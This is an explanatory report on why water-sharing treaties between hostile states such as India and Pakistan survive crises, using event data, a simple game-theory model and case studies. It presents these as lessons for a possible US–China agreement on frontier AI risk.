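# Why some agreements between rival states over shared rivers survive conflict, and what they suggest for a US–China arrangement on AI risk

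## River treaties between rivals and what it means for one to survive

A river treaty sets out how each of the states that share a river may use it. Turgul, McCracken and colleagues (2024), in *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends*, count 313 river and lake basins that cross an international border. These basins cover 47% of the world's land surface and are home to 52% of its people. Some of the states that share these basins are enemies. India and Pakistan divided the Indus rivers by treaty in 1960 and have fought several wars since, but the treaty kept working for most of that time.

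That kind of record is relevant to a newer problem, frontier AI risk. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the risk is that such a model causes large-scale harm, either because someone misuses it (for a cyberattack, say) or because its developers lose control of it. The United States and China build most of these models, they distrust each other, and an accident in one country could hurt both. Any agreement from their AI talks would have to keep working during trade wars and military crises, and shared rivers are one of the few areas with decades of evidence about what happens to agreements under such strain.

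### Why a shared river causes trouble

The states along a river, known as riparian states, are not in equal positions. The upstream state gets the water first and can dam, divert or pollute it before it reaches the downstream state. An upstream dam can ruin crops downstream without reducing the total amount of water that arrives each year, by holding water back in the planting season and releasing it during the floods.

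The downstream state also has a hard time telling whether a river is low because of drought or because somebody upstream is filling a reservoir. Circle of Blue, a news organisation that covers water, notes that upstream states control data and timing as well as headwaters and dams, and that when water is scarce, uncertainty can turn into suspicion.

The Euphrates shows how far a dispute over a shared river can escalate. David Michel's *What Causes Water Conflict?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Turkey has been building large dams and irrigation works upstream since the 1970s. Syria blamed them for its shrinking supply and backed the Kurdish insurgency inside Turkey in retaliation. Several military showdowns followed over the next decades. Michel calls the underlying problem a "security dilemma", a term from the study of arms races. A state that builds a dam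 to make its own water supply safer makes its neighbour's less safe, whether or not it means any harm. National pride makes these disputes worse. *High-resolution surface water dynamics in Earth's small and medium-sized reservoirs* (Donchyts, Winsemius and colleagues, 2022) notes that governments treat dams as symbols of nation-building, so the quarrel over a dam is often bigger than the amount of water in it would justify.

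The research that Turgul and colleagues review found only a weak association between conflict and a river having a clear upstream and downstream side. A state's position on the river is one source of leverage among several, and an army or a large economy can outweigh it. Turgul and colleagues also warn that a river may be calm because one state dominates it and its neighbours have accepted a bad deal.

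### What the treaties contain

Early treaties mostly just divided the water, as the 1906 convention between the United States and Mexico on the Rio Grande did. The allocation rule is the clause that sets who may use how much water and when. Later treaties covered pollution (Lake Constance, 1960) or joint development (the Senegal River, 1972), and since the 1990s many have tried to manage the whole basin jointly. Modern treaties usually also require each state to warn the others before it builds something, share measurements, avoid causing significant harm, and follow some procedure when they disagree.

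Many treaties also create a river basin organisation, a permanent body that manages the river for the states that share it. Some of these have large staffs and plan dams, monitor water quality and run consultations. Others are commissions of a few national representatives who meet on a schedule. There are now more than 800 treaties and 120 basin organisations, according to *Water Cooperation is Under Threat* (New Security Beat, 2026), by Susanne Schmeier, Melissa McCracken and Aaron Wolf, who run the main academic database on the subject.

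### Three senses of survival

Counting treaties is easy. It is harder to say whether a given treaty has survived a crisis, because "survive" can mean at least three things:

- Legal survival: the agreement still binds the parties in law.
- Operational survival: its bodies still meet, exchange data and handle disputes.
- Behavioural survival: the parties still act within its limits, whatever they say about it.

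A treaty can pass one of these tests and fail another. The 1995 Mekong Agreement is still in force, so it passes the legal test. But according to the New Security Beat article, some members now interpret its main duties as not applying to tributaries or to the channels that branch off the river, which leaves them free to pursue their own projects there. On the article's reading of the treaty, this fails the behavioural test, though those members would presumably reply that they are complying. The behavioural test is hard to apply when the parties disagree about where the limits are, because they will also disagree about whether anyone has crossed them.

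Operational failure tends to attract less attention. The same article describes basin organisations in Africa, including the Niger Basin Authority, that still formally exist but have no money to do their work because member states stopped paying what they had promised. Conversely, a government can renounce a treaty and still stay within its terms for years because it has not built the dams it would need to break them. India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty in 2025 makes this a real possibility.

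### Counting conflict and cooperation

Stories about famous rivers are a poor guide to what is normal, because people mostly write about the rivers where something went wrong. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a project at Oregon State University called Basins at Risk tried to correct for this by collecting every reported act of conflict or cooperation over water between states that shared a river, worldwide, from 1948 to 1999.

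According to Yoffe and Larson in *Basins at Risk*, the team searched existing political science datasets of international events for words like "dam", "river" and "irrigation", then removed false hits such as "Potsdam" and "Goldwater". One dataset of 256,373 records produced 5,300 hits, of which 388 were real water events. About half of the final data came from news archives, largely foreign broadcasts and newspapers that the US government had translated. The team excluded events internal to one country and cases where water was a weapon or a target in a war about something else.

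Each event then got a score from −7 to +7. A formal protest by Bangladesh against India at the United Nations in 1976, over the Ganges, scored −2. The opening of a pipeline that carried water from Israel to Jordan in 1995 scored +4. The totals come from Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, in *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, here with some neighbouring scores merged:

| Score | Type of event | Number, 1948–1999 |
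|---|---|---|
| +7 | States unite voluntarily over water | 0 |
| +6 | Water treaty or major alliance | 157 |
| +3 to +5 | Lesser agreements, joint projects, other support | 443 |
| +1 to +2 | Talks and friendly statements | 628 |
| 0 | Neutral | 96 |
| −1 to −2 | Protests and hostile statements | 414 |
| −3 to −4 | Hostile acts short of force | 56 |
| −5 | Small military acts | 16 |
| −6 | Extensive acts of war | 21 |
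| −7 | Declared war over water | 0 |

Of the 1,831 events, 67% were cooperative, 28% conflictive and 5% neutral. The 37 military events are about 2% of the total. Each of the 21 extensive acts of war was between two states, and 19 were about the quantity of water.

More than half of the events are only statements. Without them, 600 cooperative events remain against 93 conflictive ones, an even larger majority for cooperation, although many of those 600 are signatures on documents.

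These numbers leave out some conflict and some cooperation. The 2% figure covers only military acts by states, so it excludes other violence, such as a 1999 clash between herders and villagers on the border of Mali and Mauritania that killed 13 people and scored only −3. The data also rest on public reports, so they understate secret cooperation between enemies, the kind that matters most here. Israeli and Jordanian officials, for example, held private "picnic table talks" about the Jordan River while their countries were formally at war. The data may also miss a treaty that slowly stops functioning. Abrogating a water agreement would score −3, a level with only 50 events in 52 years, but a commission that stops meeting might not make the news.

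### When change outruns institutions

The team used the scores to test popular explanations for water conflict, and most did badly. Dry climate, water per person and dependence on farming did not predict it. General friendliness between countries was the strongest predictor of the factors they tested in a regression, but it explained only about 12% of the variation.

Their own hypothesis was that conflict becomes more likely, and more intense, when a basin changes faster than its institutions can adapt. The change can be physical, like a large dam, or political, as when an empire breaks up and several governments must share a river that one used to manage.

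The evidence on dams fits this reasonably well. The number of dams in a basin predicted nothing by itself. But among basins with many dams, the average score was +4.2 with treaties and +2.5 without. In basins with few dams the gap was smaller, +3.8 with treaties and +2.8 without. (Before averaging, the team stretched the scale so that an extensive act of war counted about 130 times as much as a mild protest, then converted the result back.) On the political side, the Middle East and South Asia had low scores in the decades after British rule ended, and scores in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union dropped in the 1990s.

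Treaties may be a symptom of good relations rather than a cause, because friendly states are the ones that sign them. Yoffe and colleagues checked for this selection effect. Pairs of states that went on to sign a treaty averaged +2.5 beforehand, and pairs that never signed averaged +2.6, so the signers did not start out any friendlier over water. Still, two governments might sign after they have already decided to get along, and the treaty would then get credit for that decision. The team also never tested its factors together in one model, because the data came at different geographic scales. The hypothesis is best treated as a plausible summary of the patterns they found.

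### Has the balance shifted since 2000?

The balance between cooperation and conflict has probably changed somewhat, though the figures quoted for this are easy to misread. *Tracking Conflict and Cooperation Over the World's International Freshwater Resources* (Caplan, McCracken and colleagues, 2023) reports that 77% of 6,400 recorded interactions since 1948 were cooperative and 19% conflictive. The cooperative share is higher than the original 67% because the paper counts each pair of countries separately, so a treaty with many signatories counts many times while a border skirmish counts once. By that measure, the original data were already 78% cooperative and 17% conflictive, so the real change is a small move towards conflict. The paper also says that conflict has risen slightly since 2000. The bigger problem is that the data stop early, as Oregon State University lists its international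 event database as covering only 1948 to 2008.

CSIS seems to overread a newer dataset, which runs to 2019, when it says that clashes over water between states have outnumbered acts of cooperation since 2017. The dataset covers events inside countries as well as between them, and Kåresdotter, the researcher at KTH in Stockholm who led the work on it, writes that the increase in conflict is particularly within countries. The combined total is therefore weak evidence about how states treat each other. Kåresdotter also writes that most of the conflicts are non-violent and that wars over water remain unlikely, but finds that cooperation has declined.

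*Water Conflict Chronology 2025 Update* (Shimabuku, Gleick and colleagues, 2025), published by the Pacific Institute, a California research group, lists 420 violent events connected to water in 2024, up from 21 in 2010. Of the 2024 events, 63% took place within countries. The violence harmed water systems in 276 of the 420, as with the bombing of pumping stations in Ukraine and wells in Gaza, and water triggered the violence in 152 (an event can fall into both groups). Basins at Risk left out attacks on water systems during wars, so the two counts can't be joined into one trend. The chronology is good evidence that armies and militias increasingly hit water systems, but much weaker evidence of whether states with a river treaty are keeping to it.

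The clearest change in river treaties is that states are signing fewer. Turgul and colleagues count over 120 agreements in the 1990s, a little over 80 in the 2000s and a little over 40 in the 2010s. Some slowdown is natural once the easy basins have agreements, but more than a third of the world's shared basins still have little or nothing in place, according to the New Security Beat article. States therefore rely more on existing agreements, some of which are in trouble.

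### Six agreements between wary neighbours

A handful of agreements have been through enough hostility, or enough plain distrust, to be worth following closely:

- The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, assigns three eastern rivers to India and most of the water of three western rivers to Pakistan.
- The Ganges treaty of December 1996 divides the dry-season flow at Farakka, near the border, between India and Bangladesh for thirty years.
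- The 1944 treaty between the United States and Mexico covers the Colorado and the Rio Grande, and a joint commission with a section in each country runs it.
- The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan includes a water annex, under which Israel delivers water to Jordan every year.
- The 1995 Mekong Agreement joins Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam in a river commission, which China, the state furthest upstream, has never joined as a member.
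- The China–India data accords, a series of memoranda that began in 2002, provide for China to send India flood-season measurements from rivers that rise in Tibet, and do not divide any water.

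## Checking whether each side loses by leaving

No police force can make India or Turkey keep to a river treaty. A government keeps to one for as long as it expects to do worse by leaving. That judgment matters most when the government is angriest, such as after a bombing or during a war. So before writing any terms, a drafter should ask whether each party would still be worse off outside the agreement at such a time.

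The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple game theory model of whether each side loses by leaving an agreement. It shows which changes make leaving more attractive and roughly how much each one matters, though it can't predict what a government will do.

### The model, with numbers

Two states share a river, and every year each of them either complies with their agreement or cheats. Four quantities matter to each state:

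- R, the reward, is what it gets in a year when both comply.
- T, the temptation, is what it gets in a year when it cheats and the other side still complies.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets in each year after the agreement has broken down.
- δ (delta), the discount factor, is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.

T is larger than R, which is larger than P. If δ is 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now. Impatience and insecurity both lower δ. A leader who sees a one-in-five chance of losing office within the year, and does not care what happens after leaving office, has a δ of at most 0.8.

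Now suppose that any violation ends cooperation for good. Game theorists call this rule a "grim trigger". A state that always complies gets R every year, and the whole stream is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and rearranging gives

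δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

The top of the fraction is what a state gains from one year of cheating, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls from that year's level once the agreement breaks down.

If two equal states each have T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so each complies if its δ is at least 0.5, which is not very demanding. An upstream state may lose much less from a breakdown, because the water reaches it first either way. If its P is 2.8, the threshold rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. This state gains 2 in the year it cheats and then loses only 0.2 a year, so even if its government did not discount the future, it would take ten years of breakdown to lose what it gained.

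One remedy is a side payment, which is money or another benefit that makes staying in the agreement worthwhile. If the downstream state pays 1 a year for as long as its neighbour complies, the upstream state's R rises to 4 and its threshold falls to 1/2.2, about 0.45. If the upstream state can collect the year's payment and then cheat, its T also rises by 1 and the threshold is about 0.63, so paying at the end of the year is safer.

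The payment also can't be so large that the payer does better by leaving. Paying 1 a year cuts the downstream state's R from 3 to 2 and raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. If both states have a δ of 0.8, only payments between about 0.24 and 1.2 a year keep both in the agreement. Money from a third party is so useful because it can raise one side's R without lowering the other's.

Then a political crisis makes hurting the enemy popular at home, which raises the upstream state's T from 5 to 8. Even with the payment, its threshold goes back up to 4/5.2, or about 0.77.

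| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ at which the state complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Upstream state that loses little from breakdown | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| The same state, with a side payment of 1 a year | 5 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| The same state, with the payment, in a crisis | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| The same state, in a crisis, without the payment | 8 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.96 |

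The "year" in this model stands for the time the other side needs to notice a violation and respond. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time and calls this period the detection lag. If it takes two years to catch a cheat, the cheat collects T twice, and the equal states above need a yearly δ of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. If it takes six months, they need only 0.25. River gauges that both sides can read shorten the lag, so, like a side payment, they help make staying in the agreement worthwhile.

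### What the model leaves out

A threat of permanent breakdown is not very believable, because both sides would gain by repairing a collapsed agreement and both know this in advance. Fearon assumes permanent breakdown (the "grim trigger") for convenience and says that nothing important in his results depends on it, but the length of the punishment changes the threshold. For the equal states, a two-year breakdown deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.62, and a one-year breakdown does not deter it at all.

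In the model, each side can also punish the other in the same way, which is not possible on many rivers. Dinar's *Patterns of Engagement* (2005) distinguishes rivers that form a border from rivers that cross it. Two states on opposite banks can each harm the other's water, though they usually harm their own too. On a river that crosses the border once, the upstream state can normally harm the downstream state but not the reverse. The downstream state has to retaliate elsewhere, for example over trade or another river. Making conduct in one matter depend on conduct in another is called issue linkage.

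People within a government can also have different values of δ. *Water rationality* (Alam, 1998), a doctoral thesis based on the World Bank's own files on the Indus, points out that officials on the ground can sabotage a deal their leaders have made, and that Pakistan's negotiators did not always agree with their government's position. Nobody can measure T in the week after a terrorist attack. The numbers in the table are invented, so they are useful only for showing the direction of each change's effect and which effects are large.

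### The case that power and interest do the work

Many scholars think a treaty's text has little to do with whether it lasts. Zeitoun and Warner argue in *Hydro-hegemony* (2006) that control of a river's water depends mainly on the balance of power between the states along it. They call one state's dominance over a river basin hydro-hegemony. The dominant state need not be upstream. Turkey dominates the Tigris and Euphrates from upstream, but Egypt dominates the Nile from the river's downstream end.

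Zeitoun and Warner argue that weaker states mostly go along with the order the dominant state prefers, because they would lose too much by resisting. The dominant state rarely needs its army for this. It can threaten sanctions, offer trade, or persuade its neighbours that the existing arrangement is normal. It can also offer a treaty that formalises the existing inequality and then hold the others to it, since nobody can enforce the treaty against the strongest party. Zeitoun and Warner count the 1994 treaty between Israel and Jordan as one of these, and they cite a complaint that the 1959 Nile agreement between Egypt and Sudan ignored every other state on the river, including Ethiopia. They accept that a dominant state can also lead in a way that benefits everyone, but they find that the three basins they study (the Nile, the Jordan, and the Tigris and Euphrates) tend towards domination.

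The model supports part of this. Fearon defines the more powerful state as the one that loses less when there is no deal, and shows that weak states accept lopsided agreements because their alternative is so bad. Suppose a weak state gets an R of only 1.5, but its P is −3 because a breakdown would hurt it badly. With T at 5, its threshold is 3.5/8, or about 0.44, which is lower than for the two equal states with a fair deal. A bad deal can therefore keep a river calm, as Turgul and colleagues warned, and the number of years a treaty has lasted won't show whether its terms are bad.

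Alam also plays down the clauses, but stresses interest more than power. In the thesis, Alam coins the term "water rationality" for the idea that even enemies will cooperate over water, because a working arrangement can secure a country's long-term supply and a war can't. Alam (2002), in *Questioning the water wars rationale*, adds that leaders' fierce public statements are poor evidence that a water war is coming. The thesis also ranks political will above technical and legal factors in producing the Indus treaty, and the timing of the breakthrough supports this. The World Bank put forward its main proposals in 1954 and 1956. The rivers and the engineering had changed little by 22 December 1958, when Pakistan accepted both proposals without reservation, soon after a military coup brought in a new government.

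Water rationality is a weak theory in two respects. It is hard to test, because when a state manages its water badly or grabs it for a short-term gain, Alam calls the policy "water irrational" rather than counting it against the theory. It also explains Pakistan much better than India. Around 80% of Pakistan's agriculture depends on the Indus, according to Just Security's *Himalayan Water Disputes Awaken the Tensions and Promises of the UN Watercourses Convention* (2025), so Pakistan clearly needed a deal. *The Great Indus Puzzle* tries to explain why India, the upstream state, kept to the treaty for so long.

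Fearon argues that the more the parties care about the future, the easier a deal is to enforce, but the harder it can be to agree on in the first place. A deal that will last for generations makes good terms worth more, so each side has a stronger reason to hold out for them. Fearon models the bargaining as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in, though delay hurts both. In this model, when the sides do not settle at once, halving the rate at which governments discount the future doubles the expected delay. Features that would make a treaty permanent can therefore also make it slower to sign. The nine years of talks over the Indus fit this pattern, although Alam attributes much of the delay to political instability in Pakistan.

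### The institutionalist reply

Institutionalists, such as the political scientists Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, agree that states are selfish. They think fear of being cheated is the main obstacle to mutually beneficial deals, and that institutions reduce this fear by providing information and making future dealings more certain. Dinar compares the two camps and also draws on the economist Scott Barrett, who argues that a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that its own terms must change the parties' incentives so that each prefers to comply.

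If that is right, a side's interest in staying comes partly from the clauses that the drafters wrote, so clauses and interests can't be fully separated. A side-payment clause raises R, and an inspection clause shortens the detection lag.

Dinar's best counterexample to the power view is the 1973 agreement between the United States and Mexico over salt in the Colorado River. In the political scientist Miriam Lowi's version of that view, a dominant state will cooperate if it is downstream and badly needs the water, but not if it is upstream. The United States was dominant and upstream, yet it signed and paid to remove salt from the water it sent to Mexico. David LeMarquand, whom Dinar cites, found that the desalting made no economic sense for the United States, which wanted to avoid looking like a bully in Latin America and to build goodwill with Mexico for other matters.

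This weakens Lowi's version but not the broader claim about interest, because the United States was still pursuing its own interests, just not in water. Drafters should recognize that a party that leaves an agreement can lose things that have little to do with the river.

There is a similar argument over the Indus today. *Indus Waters Treaty in the public discourse* (Nagabhatla and Manhas, 2026) credits the treaty's survival through wars to its well-organised allocation of the rivers. A pro-Indian rebuttal in New India Abroad, *Response to the article titled India and Pakistan still cannot agree*, argues that the durability of any such treaty depends mostly on how the upstream state behaves. This is partly right, since India could have done a lot of damage at any time. But India was also upstream and stronger during the wars of 1965 and 1971, and it kept to the treaty. Its position and strength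 can't by themselves explain why the treaty survived those wars but not the crisis of 2025.

### How the World Bank changed the sums on the Indus

Pakistan had the most to lose by signing, because some of its canals took their water from the eastern rivers, which would be assigned to India. To replace that water, Pakistan would have to build dams and long link canals from the western rivers, and it could not afford them. India was willing to pay only for the bare minimum of replacements.

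The World Bank stepped in as a mediator in 1951. It offered its "good offices", meaning it would help the two sides talk but could not impose anything, and said it would consider financing whatever they agreed on. India had already refused to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. According to Alam, India refused because it thought the court could damage its position, while the Bank might improve it.

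The Bank held talks in Washington to keep the delegates away from the press and from political pressure at home. Its president, Eugene Black, wanted as little as possible on paper so that people could change their minds. When the two governments failed to produce a joint plan, the Bank wrote its own. It also separated two questions that the parties kept combining: which works Pakistan needed and who would pay for them.

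Black and the Indian government settled on a limit of $174 million for India's share in May 1959. The Bank's vice-president, William Iliff, later recalled that he and the Indian negotiator B. K. Nehru had fixed the figure "with the help of a bottle of gin". The Bank then approached six friendly governments for the rest. The *Indus Basin Development Fund Agreement* (United Nations, 1962), which the parties signed on the same day as the treaty, lists what each one promised. The dollar values here follow Alam where available:

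| Contributor | Contribution to the fund | US$ million, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $177 million grant, $70 million loan, and rupees worth $235 million | 482 |
| India | £62.06 million, under the treaty | 174 |
| World Bank | Loan of up to $80 million | 80 |
| United Kingdom | £20.86 million grant | 58 |
| West Germany | DM 126 million grant | 30 |
| Pakistan | £0.44 million, and rupees worth £9.85 million | 29 |
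| Canada | C$22.1 million grant | 22 |
| Australia | £A6.965 million grant | 16 |
| New Zealand | £NZ1 million grant | 3 |

That comes to about $894 million. India paid less than a fifth of it, and outsiders supplied more than three-quarters. India also received $56 million in American and World Bank loans, mostly for a dam on the Beas, one of its eastern rivers.

In the worked example above, the downstream state pays the upstream state to stay. Here the upstream state, India, paid the downstream state, Pakistan, because Pakistan needed persuading to sign. India was willing to pay far less than Pakistan needed, and the sponsors covered the difference.

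Pakistan had to apply for each payment and document what it was buying, and the Bank could suspend payments if Pakistan failed to meet its obligations. The Bank also held part of India's contribution in reserve, to repay India if Pakistan asked for more than the agreed ten years to build its replacement works.

A rich sponsor also gives people a reason to hold out for more. The Bank estimated that the works in Pakistan would cost $838 million. Pakistan's planners asked for $936 million in September 1959 and almost $1.3 billion the following June, having added development projects, land purchases and customs duties. The Bank refused to go above its own figure, though in 1965 it agreed to extra money for the Tarbela Dam.

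Most writers on the treaty treat the money as the main lesson, but Alam disagrees, arguing that money for carrying out a treaty is useless until the governments are willing to sign one. The Bank had been hinting at finance since 1951, and Pakistan still took until 1958 to accept the basic plan, so money was clearly not enough. But it was probably necessary, since it is hard to see how any Pakistani government could have given up the eastern rivers without it. The United Nations text of the fund agreement records that Pakistan, in concluding the treaty, "has been influenced by" the promise of this aid.

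### When the sponsor's role shrinks

The sponsors meant their role to be temporary. The fund agreement was to end once Pakistan had finished the works or the money had run out, and the transition period had to end by 1973. After that, neither country received anything from outsiders for staying in the treaty.

The dams and canals remained, but they did not give both sides an equal reason to stay in the treaty. Pakistan had moved its irrigation onto the western rivers, which reach it through territory that India holds, so it now stood to lose even more from a breakdown. India had the eastern rivers, and Pakistan could not take them back because India is upstream on those too. The spending that got the treaty signed therefore probably left India with less to lose by leaving than it had in 1960, when it wanted the eastern rivers' water and Pakistan's canals still depended on it.

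Some Indian writers now see the treaty as simply a loss for India. Saxena, in an article on the website of India's embassy in Algiers, puts the flow of India's three rivers at about 33 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,234 cubic metres). A version of the article in Bitter Winter gives 135 million for Pakistan's three and describes India's payment as "paying to give away water". Counting the difference as a loss assumes that India could have used the western rivers if it had not signed. Alam quotes a 1950 assessment that any large diversion from the upper valley in Kashmir was hard to imagine. If that was right, India gave up much less than the figures suggest. But a government acts on its own estimate of what it would lose, even if that estimate is wrong.

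The treaty lasted another half-century after the payments ended, so a river treaty can survive ordinary years without outside money. But after the 1970s, India did not have enough to lose by leaving to keep it in the treaty through a crisis. It suspended the treaty in April 2025, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. Geneva Water Hub's *Left, Right and Centre* (2026) treats the suspension as a sign of how quickly a political shock can undo decades of cooperation. A year later, the two governments still could not agree to restore the treaty, according to Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (2026).

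Dawn's *Why the Indus Waters Treaty Matters Globally* (2025), a comment piece in the Pakistani newspaper, calls on the treaty's original sponsors to step back in, and puts their investment at $8 billion in today's money. If they funded another round of construction in Pakistan, the old weakness would remain, because India would gain no new reason to stay. A yearly benefit to India that depended on its compliance would give it one. Any drafter who has a sponsor should also repeat the calculation for the year after the last payment, with T set for a crisis. In the worked example, that is the bottom row of the table, where the upstream state stays only if its δ is at least 0.96.

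## Dividing the resource and adjusting the terms

On the Indus, the sponsors paid for a division that gave each country its own rivers. Other treaties promise the downstream state a fixed amount of water, split whatever arrives by a formula, or have the states build and own dams together. The choice determines who runs short of water in a dry year and how often two governments that may not be speaking to each other have to agree.

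### Four ways to share a river

The Indus Waters Treaty gives India the eastern rivers (the Ravi, the Beas and the Sutlej) and requires it to let the western rivers (the Indus, the Jhelum and the Chenab) flow on to Pakistan. The World Bank had first hoped that the two countries would run the whole system as a unit, and partition was its fallback. But partition suits enemies well. Once Pakistan had its link canals, neither government needed the other's consent to irrigate a field, and nobody had to measure and divide a shared flow every week.

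The partition is incomplete because the western rivers cross land that India controls. India kept the right to irrigate a limited area from them, store up to 3.6 million acre-feet, and build hydropower plants that return the water to the river. The treaty restricts the design of these plants, since gates that hold back water for turbines can also hold it back in the planting season. Most of the later disputes have been about these plants, where the two countries still have to deal with each other. Partition is also rigid. The treaty has no procedure for lending or selling water when the Ravi is full and the Chenab is low.

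A fixed volume is the easiest rule to check. Under the 1944 treaty the United States owes Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet from the Colorado every year, so checking compliance means measuring one number. When the river shrinks, the country delivering the water bears the loss, and the Congressional Research Service's *1944 U.S.-Mexico Water Treaty* (2026) notes that the Colorado's average flow has fallen significantly since 2000. But the volume is fixed only in ordinary years. In a drought the United States may cut Mexico's deliveries in similar proportion to cuts in its own consumption.

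A formula tied to the river's flow spreads a shortage between the states without anyone having to declare a drought. But both sides must accept the measurements for as long as the formula is in force, and it divides only the water that reaches the measuring point.

The states on the Senegal River mostly share dams rather than water. Mali, Mauritania and Senegal founded the Senegal River organisation (OMVS, from its French initials) in 1972, and Guinea joined in 2006. The members jointly own the main dams, including Manantali, which is entirely in Mali. They divide the costs according to expected benefits, and Manantali's electricity goes 52% to Mali, 33% to Senegal and 15% to Mauritania. In the model, joint works raise R for everyone, and a breakdown puts the electricity at risk as well as the water.

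The arrangement survived a serious crisis in 1989, when violence between Senegal and Mauritania led to mass expulsions. The two countries broke off diplomatic relations until 1992, but the organisation carried on. That is encouraging, but it was only one crisis, the two states had no long history of war, and foreign donors had paid for much of the construction. Joint ownership is harder to imagine between more hostile states, such as India and Pakistan sharing a dam in Kashmir.

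| Rule | Example | Who bears a dry year | Contact needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rivers | Indus | Whoever holds the dry river | Little, outside the exceptions | Can't move water to where it is short |
| Fixed volume | Colorado | The sender, unless a drought clause applies | Little in ordinary years | Promises can outgrow the river |
| Share of the flow | Ganges | Depends on the formula | Constant, in the dry season | Ignores use above the measuring point |
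| Jointly owned works | Senegal | All members, through lower output | Constant | Needs money and a good deal of trust |

### The Ganges formula, worked through

India opened the Farakka Barrage, a gated dam across the Ganges, in 1975. It diverts water into a canal to flush silt out of the port of Calcutta, now Kolkata. Farakka is the last control point before the river enters Bangladesh, so Bangladesh does not get the water sent down the canal.

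The 1996 treaty on sharing the Ganges at Farakka divides the flow at the barrage from 1 January to 31 May each year, in periods of about ten days. The unit is the cusec, or cubic foot per second, which is about 28 litres a second. The basic formula has three bands:

- At 70,000 cusecs or less, each country gets half.
- Between 70,000 and 75,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India gets the rest.
- At 75,000 or more, India gets 40,000 and Bangladesh gets the rest.

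From 11 March to 10 May, when the river is usually at its lowest, the treaty also guarantees 35,000 cusecs to each country in turn. Bangladesh receives the guaranteed amount on 11–20 March, 1–10 April and 21–30 April, and India on 21–31 March, 11–20 April and 1–10 May. The guarantee affects how the water is divided only when the flow is below 70,000 cusecs.

| Flow at Farakka (cusecs) | When | India | Bangladesh |
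|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Any period | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 72,000 | Any period | 37,000 | 35,000 |
| 60,000 | Outside the guaranteed periods | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 60,000 | Bangladesh's guaranteed turn | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| 60,000 | India's guaranteed turn | 35,000 | 25,000 |

The guarantee gives neither country more water overall. At a steady 60,000 cusecs, Bangladesh gets 35,000 in one ten-day period and 25,000 in the next, instead of 30,000 in both. If the river matched the 1949–1988 averages in the treaty's schedule, each country would get almost exactly half the water over the six periods. The guarantee only changes the timing, so that farmers (or the port) get more water for ten days and then less for the next ten.

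The bands determine which country absorbs a change in the river's flow. Above 75,000 cusecs, India's share is fixed and Bangladesh takes every gain and loss. On the schedule's averages, the flow drops from 107,516 cusecs in early January to 79,106 in late February, and Bangladesh's share falls by the full 28,410. Between 75,000 and 70,000, India takes the whole loss. Below 70,000, the two countries split it, except during the guaranteed turns.

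The formula is weakest when the river is very low. If the flow is 50,000 cusecs in April, one country gets just 15,000 because it is the other's turn for the larger share. Below 50,000, the treaty requires the two governments to start consultations immediately and make emergency adjustments according to "equity, fair play and no harm to either party". It doesn't quantify those principles or provide a fallback if the talks fail, and India keeps operating the gates in the meantime.

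An earlier agreement, from 1977, gave Bangladesh a firmer guarantee. Its schedule listed an amount for Bangladesh in each period, and India had to release at least 80% of that amount however low the river fell. The 1996 treaty guarantees 90%, but of a share that itself shrinks with the river, and only when the governments have reviewed the formula and failed to agree on changes. If the flow is 60,000 cusecs, which the formula would split equally, India may then release 27,000 cusecs instead of 30,000. On that wording, India does slightly better after a failed review than under the original formula, which gives it an odd incentive to let reviews fail.

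Water taken upstream of Farakka is a bigger problem. India promised only to make "every effort" to protect the average flow at Farakka. Suppose 72,000 cusecs would arrive there if Indian users upstream took nothing. Outside the guaranteed periods, Bangladesh would get 35,000 and India 37,000. If those users take 12,000, Farakka receives 60,000 and each country gets 30,000. Bangladesh loses 5,000 and India's total rises to 42,000, even though India has followed the formula exactly. Geo News' *India-Bangladesh water treaty vital to millions nears expiry* (2026) reports that Bangladesh wants any new arrangement to take account of the dams built upstream since 1996. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) more broadly criticizes the treaty for dividing the flow without sharing the value and uses of the river.

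### Five-year cycles, debts and minutes

The 1944 treaty deals with drought on the Rio Grande by averaging Mexico's deliveries over several years. Mexico owes the United States a third of the flow of certain Mexican tributaries, which must average at least 350,000 acre-feet a year over a five-year cycle. Mexico can therefore send little in a dry year and catch up in a wet one, provided the total reaches 1.75 million acre-feet. If an extraordinary drought, which the treaty does not define, or a serious accident to its waterworks prevents even that, Mexico must make up the shortfall in the next cycle on top of the new amount. The official text, *Utilization of Waters of the Colorado and Tijuana Rivers* (1944), also cancels any shortfall when the American share of the main border reservoirs fills up, so one very wet season can erase what Mexico owes.

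For decades the arrangement accommodated shortfalls without collapsing. Mexico missed its target in several cycles after 1994 but later delivered the water it owed. For instance, it ended the 2010–2015 cycle 15% short and had made up the difference by early 2016. Counting these late deliveries, the Environmental Law Institute's *Minute 331* says that Mexico has never ultimately failed to meet its obligation.

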